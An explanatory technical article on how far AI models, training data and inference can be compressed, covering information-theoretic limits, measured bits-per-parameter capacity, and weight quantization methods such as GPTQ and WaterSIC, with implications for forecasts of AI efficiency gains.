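# Limits to compressing AI models, training data and inference, and what they mean for future efficiency gains

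## What compression means here and why forecasters ask about its limits

AI systems have become much cheaper to train and run at a given level of ability. Better chips account for part of the saving. Much of the rest comes from compression, in the broad sense of fitting the same ability into fewer resources. Some forecasters assume that compression can continue for many more factors of ten, which raises the question of where it must stop.

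A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Large models have billions of them. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing each token takes many floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Engineers can try to store each weight in fewer bits, build the network with fewer weights, or train it on less text. They can also try to reduce the memory that holds the earlier part of a long document while the model works on it, and the computation used for each answer. Reducing one of these often increases another (a smaller model may need more training text to reach the same ability), so a limit on any one of them is not necessarily a limit on overall efficiency.

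### Entropy and the cost of a coin flip

The oldest results on such limits come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Suppose someone wants to send a friend the record of a thousand fair coin flips. Because the two outcomes are equally likely, each flip takes one bit, and no code can bring the average below a thousand bits for the whole record. Now suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time. An outcome of probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of information, which is 0.152 bits for heads and 3.32 bits for tails. The average, called the entropy of the coin, is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.469 bits per flip, so a thousand flips should take about 469 bits.

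A file cannot contain half a bit, so the sender has to encode flips in groups. For each pair, the sender can write 0 for two heads (81% of pairs), 10 for heads then tails (9%), 110 for tails then heads (9%) and 111 for two tails (1%). The average pair takes 1.29 bits, or 0.645 bits per flip. Longer groups come closer to 0.469 bits per flip, and by Shannon's source coding theorem no code can average less than that. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) starts its account of language models from this theorem.

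The theorem concerns lossless codes, which let the receiver recover the record exactly. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) distinguishes these from lossy compression, which permits only an approximate reconstruction. Lossy compression has its own floor, the rate-distortion limit, which is the fewest bits that can represent something at a given average error. If the friend can accept 5% of the flips being wrong, the floor for the biased coin drops from 469 bits per thousand flips to about 183. At 10% it drops to zero, because the friend can write down "heads" a thousand times without receiving anything. That record is 90% accurate but useless to anyone who wants to know when the tails came up. Engineers face the same difficulty when they round off a network's weights, because the number of bits they can save depends on which errors they count.

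### Why a predictor is also a compressor

The coin code works because the sender knows the probabilities. Nobody knows the true probabilities of English text, but a language model estimates them by assigning a probability to every possible next token at each position. Arithmetic coding, a procedure from the 1970s, turns such estimates into a lossless code. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the part that belongs to the token that occurred, and repeats the division inside that part for the next token.

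For the biased coin, the sequence heads, heads, tails narrows the interval first to 0–0.9, then to 0–0.81, and finally to 0.729–0.81. The final width, 0.081, is the probability of the whole sequence. Identifying that interval takes about log2(1/0.081), or 3.6 bits, plus a bit or two for rounding. Rounding happens once per message, so it adds little to the total for a long text. Each token therefore takes about log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. The receiver recovers the text by running the same model and making the same divisions.

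The total number of bits needed to encode a text is the model's cross-entropy on it, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) accordingly attributes compression performance almost entirely to the quality of the predictions. The average per token is the loss, measured in bits or nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Delétang and colleagues point out that developers minimise this same quantity when they train a language model, so training amounts to a search for a better compressor of text. A poor model needs extra bits. Someone who encodes the biased coin as though it were fair uses 1 bit per flip instead of 0.469, and the extra 0.531 bits measure the error in the model.

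Loss cannot fall to zero, because writers have some freedom in how they continue most passages. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) treats this entropy of language as a floor under both prediction and compression. It reports that the ordinary file compressor gzip needs 2.58 bits per byte of Wikipedia text, while a transformer (the standard design of language model) trained on modest hardware needs 0.85. On a different and harder collection of text, two much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1, reach 0.55 and 0.54. A model's loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy, so the closeness of those last two figures might mean that the floor is near, or equally that two developers with similar methods and budgets got similar results.

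### Counting the model in the total

The receiver in this scheme needs a copy of the model, so a fair count of the compressed size has to include it. Delétang and colleagues counted the model at two bytes per parameter when they compressed one gigabyte of Wikipedia. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Model not counted | Model counted |
|---|---|---|
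| gzip, on the whole file | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, is the best predictor of the four but by far the worst compressor of this one file, because its weights take up 140 times as much space as the text. The size of the model plus the size of the data encoded with its help is one form of description length, the number of bits in a description that reproduces the data. For every body of text, there is a model size beyond which extra parameters add more bits to the model than they remove from the encoded text, and that size grows with the amount of text.

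Instead of the weights, the sender can transmit the training script, a short piece of code, and let the receiver train the same network step by step while decoding. Delétang and colleagues mention this alternative but set it aside because both sides would have to do the computation for training. It replaces gigabytes of weights with a small program and a lot of computation, which suggests that the size of a weight file is a poor guide to how short a description of the model could be.

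### Squeezing a network and finding the smallest program

Discussions of compression limits often mix two questions. One is how far engineers can compress a given network while keeping it working. Experiments can answer this, at least for the methods that people have tried. Delétang and colleagues compressed the 16-bit weights of a 38-million-parameter transformer to 92.2% of their original size with gzip and 89.1% with LZMA2, a stronger compressor. Ordinary lossless compression therefore saves little space on weights, and larger savings have to come from methods that change the network slightly.

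The other question is how small *any* program with the same behaviour could be, whether or not it resembles the network. For example, a few lines of ordinary code would match a network that had learned to add by training on millions of sums, but no amount of rounding or trimming the network's weights would produce that code.

The formal version of this idea is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A 32-character string that repeats "ab" has a short program ("write ab 16 times"), but 32 characters picked at random usually have no program shorter than a copy of the string itself. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. In theory, Kolmogorov complexity is the ideal that every predictor approximates. Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that mixes all possible programs, giving more weight to shorter ones.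 On any data, its total code length exceeds that of any other predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose one could, and that it were a billion bits long. A programmer could add a few lines to make it go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds two billion bits. The whole program would be barely more than a billion bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under two billion bits can print, which is a contradiction.

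Any working compressed model gives an upper bound on the minimum size, but lower bounds for particular objects are hard to prove. A counting argument shows that fewer than one in 500 strings of any given length has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself, so nearly all strings are close to incompressible. But no fixed set of axioms can prove that a specific string's complexity exceeds a certain threshold. No theorem therefore gives the size of the smallest capable model, and failing to find a smaller one is only weak evidence that none exists.

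Even if the minimum were known, it would answer only part of forecasters' question, because Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time. The shortest program might need an enormous amount of computation to produce a single answer.

Limits on compression can be proved when the content a model must hold is random and its distribution is known. A model that can recite a million independent, random ten-digit numbers must contain at least about 33 million bits on average, whatever its design, because that is the entropy of the list. Such proofs don't apply to most of what people want from AI systems, because it is not like a list of random numbers.

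### Downward and upward gains

Efficiency gains can be downward, which means reaching the same ability with fewer resources, or upward, which means reaching more ability with the same resources. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, describes both with a line that shows ability rising with training computation. Better software moves the line to the left. If the new line is parallel to the old one, a method that cuts the computation needed for today's ability tenfold (one order of magnitude, or OOM) also lets today's computation achieve what previously took ten times as much. Effective compute is therefore physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

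A technique can reduce the computation needed to match an existing model without helping developers build a more capable one. Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one (the teacher), is the clearest example. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early case that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training computation. That 3% doesn't include the computation used to train the teacher. If the largest existing model took 10^25 FLOP to train, using another 10^25 FLOP to imitate it does not produce a more capable model.

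*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives another reason to distinguish upward from downward gains. It estimates the room left for upward improvement, and a note adds that the room for downward improvement could be much smaller, because shrinking the computing budget eventually runs into a hard limit. On this view, nobody will train a human-level system with the computation GPT-4 uses in a single pass, or get a top expert's performance out of a pocket calculator. Neither claim has been proved, though both are hard to doubt. Much of the gain from compression in practice is downward, so its successes do not automatically carry over to forecasts of how capable AI systems can become.

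### Three grades of limit

Some limits in this field are known with more certainty than others. A *proved bound*, such as the source coding theorem, is a theorem under stated assumptions, and it can mislead only where those assumptions don't fit the case. A *measured ceiling* is a regularity that has held across the models and methods researchers have tried, though a better method may break it next year. An *estimated limit* is a judgement about what is possible, often assembled from several smaller guesses. The existence of a limit can also be more certain than its value. A theorem implies that language has an entropy floor below which no model's loss can fall, but every published value for that floor is a measurement or an estimate.

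An estimated limit can rest on little evidence. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from Forethought, bases its estimated range partly on the gain from fundamental improvements on the brain's learning algorithm, which it puts at 3 to 30 times. A commenter asked why the figure was not 300, or 3 million, since the known physical limits hardly constrain it. The author replied that he had interviewed people about how large such gains might be and had others review the results. He called this part of the estimate "especially ungrounded" and agreed that he had probably understated the uncertainty. The commenter's criticism seems right, though an estimate with so little evidence behind it could also be too high.

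### The stake for forecasts

Forecasters ask about these limits because several of them expect a feedback loop. If AI systems take over the research that makes AI software more efficient, each improvement adds to the research effort behind the next one, and the loop could run on existing hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* raises the possibility of dramatically more advanced systems within months, even with fixed computing power. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a self-described rough research note, argues that the possible increase in capability is smaller if software is already close to its limits and could be extreme if the limits are very high. Forethought's range for the remaining room, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, is an estimate of this upward limit. Downward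 limits, on how far the cost of a fixed ability can fall, partly determine who will be able to afford a dangerous capability, which is a separate worry. Epoch AI describes a case in which frontier models become good enough to help novices develop bioweapons, and software then improves so quickly that the novices can soon train such models themselves.

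## How many facts a parameter can hold

A model that can't search an outside source must store all 33 million bits of a million random ten-digit numbers in its weights to reproduce them. The number of weights and the size of each therefore limit how many such facts it can store.

### Counting the settings of a network

A network with N weights of b bits each cannot hold more than N × b bits of arbitrary facts. Each weight has 2^b possible values, so the whole network has 2^(N×b) possible settings. Each setting gives one set of answers, so two different lists of facts need two different settings. If there are more possible lists than settings, some lists cannot be stored.

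There are 12 × 12 × 12, or 1,728, possible lists of three people's birth months. A network with two 4-bit weights has only 256 possible settings, so no design could let it learn whichever list came up. A network with three such weights has 4,096, which might be enough. By the same reasoning, a network that can learn any list of a million ten-digit numbers needs at least 2.1 million 16-bit weights, or 4.2 million 8-bit weights.

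Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, prove a version of this bound for models that are only partly right. A model that gives probability p to the correct one of T equally likely answers must hold at least log2(p × T) bits for that fact. For example, a model that gives the right birth month a 50% chance still needs 2.6 of the full 3.6 bits. The bound applies only to facts drawn at random. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a programmer could write any one fixed list into the network's code, and the network would then need no weights to reproduce it.

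### Two bits per parameter

The counting argument gives a network's maximum capacity, but training may use only part of it. To measure how much, Allen-Zhu and Li used biographies of fictional people, whose information content they could calculate exactly. Each person has a gender, birth date, birth city, university, main subject and employer, all drawn at random. The birth date is one of 67,200 and takes 16 bits, while the birth city is one of 200 and takes 7.6 bits. All the attributes of one person come to 47.6 bits, and the name adds about 7 more if there are a million people. The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but this follows from the employer and adds no information.

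Allen-Zhu and Li turned these attributes into short English biographies, with 50 possible sentences for each attribute and the sentences in random order. They then trained networks on the biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. The networks had 1 million to 500 million parameters and were built on the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

The number of stored bits was calculated by adding up the model's loss on the tokens that carry each fact, ignoring the wording around them. Recording a birth city from a known list of 200 takes 7.6 bits. If a model gives the right city a 90% chance, recording it takes only 0.15 bits, so the model is counted as storing the other 7.5. A model that guesses at random is counted as storing none. The capacity ratio is the total number of stored bits divided by the number of parameters.

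When each fact had come up 1,000 times in training, the best networks reached a capacity ratio of at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Networks that needed to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned almost everything. A million people would therefore fit into roughly 30 million parameters. The ratio hardly changed with depth or width, and it held when Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the biographies with random identity codes of many lengths. Two later designs, LLaMA and Mistral, reached about the same ratio.

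The networks could also use most of what they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li trained them further on questions about half of the people ("What is Anya's birthday?") and then asked about the other half. Accuracy fell noticeably, by a factor of 1.2, only in networks at the very limit of their capacity. The networks needed to see each person's biography in varied wording to answer these questions. When each person had a single fixed biography, the networks memorised the text but could answer almost no questions about it.

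### Exposures, junk and experts

An exposure is one appearance of a fact in training, in any wording. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, the capacity ratio fell to about 1 bit per parameter. A large collection of text may mention the capital of the United States a thousand times and an obscure date once, so a model trained on it probably stores common facts more efficiently than rare ones.

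Much of the text on the web contains little worth learning. To imitate it, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training tokens with junk biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom the network saw once or never. When the network saw each useful fact 100 times, the junk reduced its capacity for those facts by a factor of up to 20. More training recovered most of the loss, but capacity after 1,000 exposures with junk was still 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without it. Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did not reduce capacity.

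Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the harm from junk data by putting a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org". The loss in capacity at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 exposures the network matched the result for 100 exposures without junk. The network learned to use the token without being told what it meant. Because more exposures and a label both help so much, junk seems mainly to slow learning and probably takes up little of the available capacity.

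Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks called experts. A network with 32 experts per layer used 8.8% of its parameters on each token. Its capacity ratio, counting all the parameters, was lower than that of a model without experts by a factor of only 1.3 after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1.5 after 100. This design greatly reduces the computation for each token, but the model needs slightly more parameters to store the same facts.

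### Why other experiments find other constants

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity using random strings instead of facts or English. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained exactly 704 bits and no pattern to learn. They trained each network on larger and larger sets of strings until the total it memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.9 million parameters, for example, held about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings.

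These networks had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but used those to test whether an outsider could tell which texts had been in the training data. They call their capacity figure a lower bound because training does not always find the best possible weights.

The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter is higher than the estimate of 2 partly because the tasks differ. Morris and colleagues count any string their network can continue, even if it can't answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks had to handle many wordings of the same fact and connect each name with the right answers. That used some of their capacity, but only the facts count toward the 2 bits.

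The amount of training also differs. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 strings each, so a network with 36,000 strings to learn saw each one more than 50,000 times. When they gave one network 8 million strings, it saw each about 250 times and memorised only a little over half as much as at its plateau. Neither paper separates the effect of the task from that of longer training.

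*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower figure of 0.785 bits per parameter. Song and Ye measured capacity for a study of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later finds the general rule behind them. Their networks had about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters and learned to match random inputs of four tokens with random labels worth 6.8 bits each. They trained with strong weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both tend to make memorisation harder. Song and Ye describe the result as the storage achieved in their set-up and do not claim that it is the most such a network could hold.

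Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that language models may be able to hold much more knowledge than earlier estimates implied. They trained one-layer networks on random facts in the form of triples, such as "Paris, capital of, France", and searched for the narrowest network that could recall all of them. (A network's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token.) They allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact and tuned the training settings far more thoroughly than earlier researchers had. The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and a width of 19 was enough for 49,920 facts.

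The 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits. At width 19, the network's layers have 4,617 parameters, which could hold fewer than 150,000 bits even at 32 bits each. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, which has one row of 19 numbers for every person, place or relation and so grows with the data. Basareh and colleagues report that this table makes up 99% of the parameters at that size. When they count every parameter, the ratio is between 2.04 and 2.19 for all six of their larger datasets and shows signs of levelling off.

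| Experiment | What the networks stored | Largest network (parameters) | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Facts in English biographies | 500 million | 2.0–2.3 at best |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Facts in English biographies | 500 million | about 1 at best |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 20 million | about 3.6 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 21,000 | about 0.8 |
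| Basareh and colleagues, larger datasets | Random triples | 320,000 | 2.0–2.2 |

Basareh and colleagues' networks saw each fact up to 40,000 times and still stored about 2 bits per parameter, which makes longer training a less likely explanation for the gap between 2 and 3.6. But Basareh and colleagues required perfect recall, while Morris and colleagues also counted partial memorisation, so the comparison isn't conclusive. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual knowledge to estimate the size of undisclosed models, cites a range of 2 to 4 bits. That range seems reasonable for well-trained networks, but it is a measured ceiling, and Song and Ye's figure shows that networks trained by a different method can store far less.

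### What theory says about the constant

Measured capacity consistently grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Recent theory offers an explanation based on associative memories, an old idea from neural network research, in which each fact links a key (a list of numbers that stands for "capital of France") to a value (a list that stands for "Paris"). The simplest version multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key to produce a grid, then adds together the grids for all the facts. Multiplying the combined grid by a fact's key returns the right value plus some interference from the other facts. The lookup works as long as the right value stands out from this interference.

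A transformer's two main kinds of layer are attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each position separately. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) treats the weights of both kinds as associative memories. It proves that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact if the number of parameters in either kind of layer grows in proportion to the number of facts, apart from logarithmic factors. This fits an experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the feed-forward layers and still got about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures.

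Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, design a feed-forward layer that stores facts without any training by gradual adjustment. Its margin, the amount by which the right answer beats the strongest wrong one, is at least

1 − C × √(F × log F / (m × d)),

where F is the number of facts, m is the width of the hidden part of the layer, d is the length of the keys and values, and C is a constant. The layer has a number of parameters proportional to m × d, so the margin stays above zero as long as the parameters exceed some multiple of F × log F. The counting argument gives the same rate of growth, because F facts with F possible answers each contain F × log2(F) bits. No design can improve on that rate if each parameter has a fixed number of bits. The layer of Garcia and colleagues reaches it when the weights are exact numbers, and with weights of limited precision it needs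 more bits by a further logarithmic factor.

This explains why capacity rises linearly but not how steeply. Layers trained in the ordinary way need 6 to 10 times fewer parameters than the best construction of Garcia and colleagues, which needs 10 to 104 times fewer than the earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues. No theorem yet gives the figure of 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter for a transformer. Morris and colleagues mention that research going back to 1965 found a limit of 2 bits per parameter for single-layer networks, but its agreement with Allen-Zhu and Li's result may be a coincidence.

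Garcia and colleagues also found that a transformer can't always use a fact it has stored. The attention layer passes on a slightly distorted key, and the distortion grows with the amount of irrelevant text around the question. The margin therefore has to be clearly above zero, which takes more parameters than storage alone. This might be another reason usable facts need more parameters than random strings.

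Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorise N facts with a number of parameters that grows only as the square root of N, apart from logarithmic factors. This seems to contradict the counting argument, but the proof must rely on extremely precise parameters. A trillion random yes-or-no facts contain a trillion bits, so a million parameters could hold them only if each had about a million bits, and real weights have 32 or fewer.

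### How much room is left in a weight

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their networks with 16-bit numbers and then rounded the weights to 8 bits. The networks lost almost none of their stored facts, even when they were already holding as many as they could. An 8-bit weight that stores 2 bits of facts uses a quarter of its space, so no method can reduce the memory for those facts by more than a further factor of 4. If 8-bit weights could also hold the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured, the limit would be a factor of 2.2.

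Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. With that rounding method, storing the same facts takes more space at 4 bits than at 8. To store 14 billion bits of facts, a developer would need 20 billion parameters at 4 bits each (10 gigabytes), but only 7 billion at 8 bits (7 gigabytes). The minimum from the counting argument is 1.75 gigabytes. Precision beyond 8 bits seems to add little capacity. Morris and colleagues found that training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

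The factor of 4 applies to arbitrary facts, but many real facts follow from others. If Anna is Ben's sibling, then Ben is Anna's sibling. Basareh and colleagues tested networks on symmetric relations like this one and on chains, such as a parent's mother being a grandmother. With 360 or more facts, the networks needed less width than they did for random facts. But the advantage disappeared when Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier researchers had done. Training can therefore fail to exploit a regularity that would save space, and current models may well contain redundancy of this kind, though nobody knows how much.

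Ordinary text has far more regularity than lists of facts, and models depend on it. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 29 billion bits, or one five-hundredth of a bit per token, so nearly everything it can do with that text has to come from general patterns. In their own experiments on web text, networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity and only then began to improve on text they had not seen.

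### Could 7 billion parameters hold Wikipedia and the textbooks?

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Their largest test network had 500 million parameters, so the 14 billion bits are an extrapolation by a factor of 14. The ratio was steady over the whole range they tested, so the capacity figure is fairly safe.

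The other half, the amount of knowledge in Wikipedia and textbooks, is much less certain. Allen-Zhu and Li put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and textbooks at no more than 16 billion (100,000 books of 160,000 words). They believe these 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than about 0.68 bits per word, but they did not measure it.

For comparison, the example the paper prints of its invented biographies has 54 words and carries 47.6 bits, not counting the name, or 0.88 bits per word. For the claim to be true, real reference works must on average be about a quarter less dense than this example. That is plausible for textbooks, which explain things at length and repeat one another. Wikipedia is harder to judge, because many of its articles are full of names, dates and figures.

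The text itself would not fit in the model. Badger and Neligeorge's figure of about 0.55 bits per byte for two large language models is roughly 3.3 bits per word, if a word with its space takes six bytes. At that rate, the 20.5 billion words would need about 68 billion bits, nearly five times the model's capacity. Most of those bits record the choice of words, which a model can omit without losing any facts. But the two models already stored many of the facts, so the figure leaves out some of the knowledge a new model would have to store.

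Even if the facts fit, the model needs about 1,000 exposures to each one. At 100 exposures, its capacity is only about 7 billion bits, and junk in the training text could reduce that further. The claim therefore applies to a model of this size after ideal training, and existing models with 7 billion parameters probably hold much less.

A separate estimate suggests that storing recorded facts in general would take far more parameters. Lu and colleagues (2024), reviewed by Basareh and colleagues, calculated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a public database of facts, in 100 passes through the data. Recall in their experiments kept improving up to about 1,000 passes, so the figure is probably too high. If longer training doubled capacity, as it did for Allen-Zhu and Li, the model would still need about 500 billion parameters.

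## How few bits each weight needs

Developers have usually trained language models with 16-bit weights, although a weight seems to hold only 2 to 4 bits of facts. How many of the extra bits they can remove depends on what the compressed model must preserve. Storing the weights exactly takes far more bits than storing a network that behaves almost the same, and a network trained to work with low-precision weights may need even fewer.

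### Exact compression

The common 16-bit format, bfloat16, works like scientific notation in powers of two. One bit holds the sign, eight bits hold the exponent, and seven hold the mantissa, which places the number between one power of two and the next. In this format, 0.0137 is stored as 1.75 × 2^-7, where the exponent is -7 and the mantissa represents the 0.75.

Eight exponent bits allow numbers from about 10^-38 to 10^38, but most weights are of similar size. Suppose they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/64. About 30% of them are then between 1/128 and 1/64 in size, 27% are between 1/64 and 1/32, and 19% are between 1/256 and 1/128. Weights in the same range have the same exponent, so three of the 256 possible exponents cover three-quarters of the weights, and the entropy of the exponent is only about 2.5 bits.

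*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) reports that the exponents of real networks carry 2 to 3 bits. The sign carries about 1 bit and the mantissa 6 to 7, because both are nearly random. Xu puts the total at 10 to 12 bits, although these parts add up to only 9 to 11. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 10.5 bits per weight for the Llama 3 models. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of 11 to 12 bits in models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Exact compression can therefore save at most about a third of the space.

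Gzip shrank Delétang and colleagues' small transformer by only 8%, but codes designed for weights get much closer to the weights' entropy. Tan and colleagues' code comes within 0.1 bits per weight of that entropy and unpacks small blocks of weights just before the chip multiplies them. The freed memory let a server running Qwen-14B process 75 requests at once instead of 47 and raised its output by up to 1.2 times.

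Tan and colleagues also report savings of up to ten times, but only for weights already rounded to 4 bits by a simple method. Most of the rounded weights share a few values, so a 4-bit weight may carry as little as 0.4 bits of information, and exact compression cannot restore the information lost in rounding. AWQ, a more careful 4-bit format, adjusts the scale for each small group of weights. Exact compression saves only about 9% to 23% on group formats like this.

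All these entropies treat the weights as separate draws from a fixed distribution. A code that exploited relations between weights could do better, so the measured ceiling of a one-third saving applies only to codes that treat each weight separately. Most of the remaining 10 or so bits describe digits that hardly affect the network's performance, so rounding can save much more.

### Why each bit divides the error by four

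A layer multiplies a list of input numbers, X, by a table of weights, W, to produce the outputs WX. Quantization replaces W with a rounded table, Ŵ. The layer-wise output error is the squared difference between WX and ŴX, averaged over the inputs the layer receives when the model reads a sample of ordinary text. Most methods for quantizing a finished model are designed to keep this error small, one layer at a time.

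*High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) uses a simple case to show how rounding error depends on the number of bits. If the permitted values are a distance ε apart, rounding moves a weight by up to ε/2 in either direction, and the average squared error is ε²/12. One more bit doubles the number of permitted values, which halves ε and divides the average squared error by four. For weights spread evenly between -0.5 and 0.5, the average squared error is 0.00033 with 4 bits and 0.00008 with 5.

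The theoretical minimum error falls at the same rate. Suppose a layer's weights follow a bell curve and its inputs are unrelated and equally strong. With R bits per weight, no rounding method can then bring the error below 1/4^R of the variance of the output, which is 0.4% at 4 bits, 6% at 2 bits and 25% at 1 bit. A language model has dozens of layers, and each passes its errors on to the next.

Real inputs differ in strength, and a good code can take advantage of this. Suppose one input has 16 times the variance of another, so that errors in its weight count 16 times as much. If both weights get 4 bits, the total error is proportional to 16 + 1, or 17. Moving one bit from the weak input's weight to the strong input's weight divides the first term by four and multiplies the second by four, so the total drops to 4 + 4, or 8. Information theorists call the best division of bits waterfilling.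 When bits are scarce, waterfilling gives none to the weights whose inputs matter least.

### What GPTQ and WaterSIC do

A layer's inputs are also correlated, so one rounding error can cancel another. Suppose two inputs are always equal, both have a weight of 0.4, and the rounded weights must be whole numbers. The correct output is 0.8 times the inputs' shared value. Rounding each weight separately gives 0 and 0, so the output is always 0.

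GPTQ, a widely used method from 2023, rounds the weights in order. It rounds the first weight to 0, calculates how this changes the output, and adds 0.4 to the second weight to make up for it. The second weight is now 0.8 and rounds to 1. The output becomes 1 times the input, so the error shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2.

In a full layer, GPTQ works through the table column by column, where a column holds all the weights that multiply one input. After rounding a column, it adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to cancel as much of the error as possible. This doesn't always give the best rounding. Finding the best one is an instance of the closest vector problem, which has no known fast general method, and GPTQ is the same as a standard approximate method for that problem.

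GPTQ uses the same spacing between permitted values in every column, whereas WaterSIC, by Lifar and colleagues, chooses the spacing for each column separately. It first measures how much of each column's input is independent of the inputs whose columns have yet to be rounded, because later adjustments cannot correct errors in that part. The larger this part is, the finer the spacing. WaterSIC then rounds and adjusts as GPTQ does, and compresses the whole numbers with an entropy code, a lossless code that can average less than one bit per number, as in the biased coin example. In the example with two equal inputs, the first weight would get no bits, because the second can be adjusted to make up for it.

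Lifar and colleagues prove that WaterSIC's error is at most 1.42 times the smallest possible error, whatever the correlations between the inputs. An extra 0.255 bits per weight makes up for that factor, so the method is within 0.255 bits per weight of the rate-distortion limit. The gap exists because WaterSIC rounds numbers one at a time, so its possible errors fill a high-dimensional cube. An ideal code's errors would fill a ball, which has a smaller average squared error for the same volume. Rounding numbers jointly in groups would close part of the gap but make the entropy code more complicated.

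The proof assumes that the weights are independent draws from a bell curve and that the layer has very many outputs. It holds only in the limit of many bits per weight and covers one layer at a time. Under these conditions, a developer who has used WaterSIC to reach 4 bits per weight could save at most another 6% with a better code.

GPTQ has no such guarantee and can be arbitrarily far from the limit. It does much better after a random rotation, which replaces the inputs with random mixtures of themselves and changes the weights to match. This spreads the importance of a few very strong inputs over all the columns. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy estimate that GPTQ with rotation needs only about 0.1 more bits per weight than WaterSIC on the layers of Llama-3-8B.

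*How Much Does Random Rotation Help GPTQ?* (Li, 2026) extended the comparison to 96 sets of layer inputs from Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models. The median gap between rotated GPTQ and WaterSIC was 0.04 bits, and the largest was 0.36. The paper also proved that rotation cannot help this much in general, and that the gap could be 2 to 5 bits for artificial inputs with the same ratio between the strongest and weakest directions. Real layers avoid this worst case because most of their inputs are of similar strength and only a few are extreme. So at high precision, current methods typically come within about 0.3 bits of the limit for copying a layer.

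### What happens to the whole model

Small errors in every layer can still make a model much less capable, so Lifar and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters and a perplexity of 9.76 before quantization. The fine-tuned version of WaterSIC adjusts the scale of each row and column after rounding, and the GPTQ version includes an entropy code.

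| Bits per weight (approximate for GPTQ) | GPTQ | WaterSIC | WaterSIC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.66 | 9.92 | 9.91 |
| 3 | 13.99 | 10.57 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 86.80 | 16.19 | 13.59 |
| 1.5 | over 1,000 | 30.73 | 18.50 |
| 1 | not reported | 82.44 | 30.47 |

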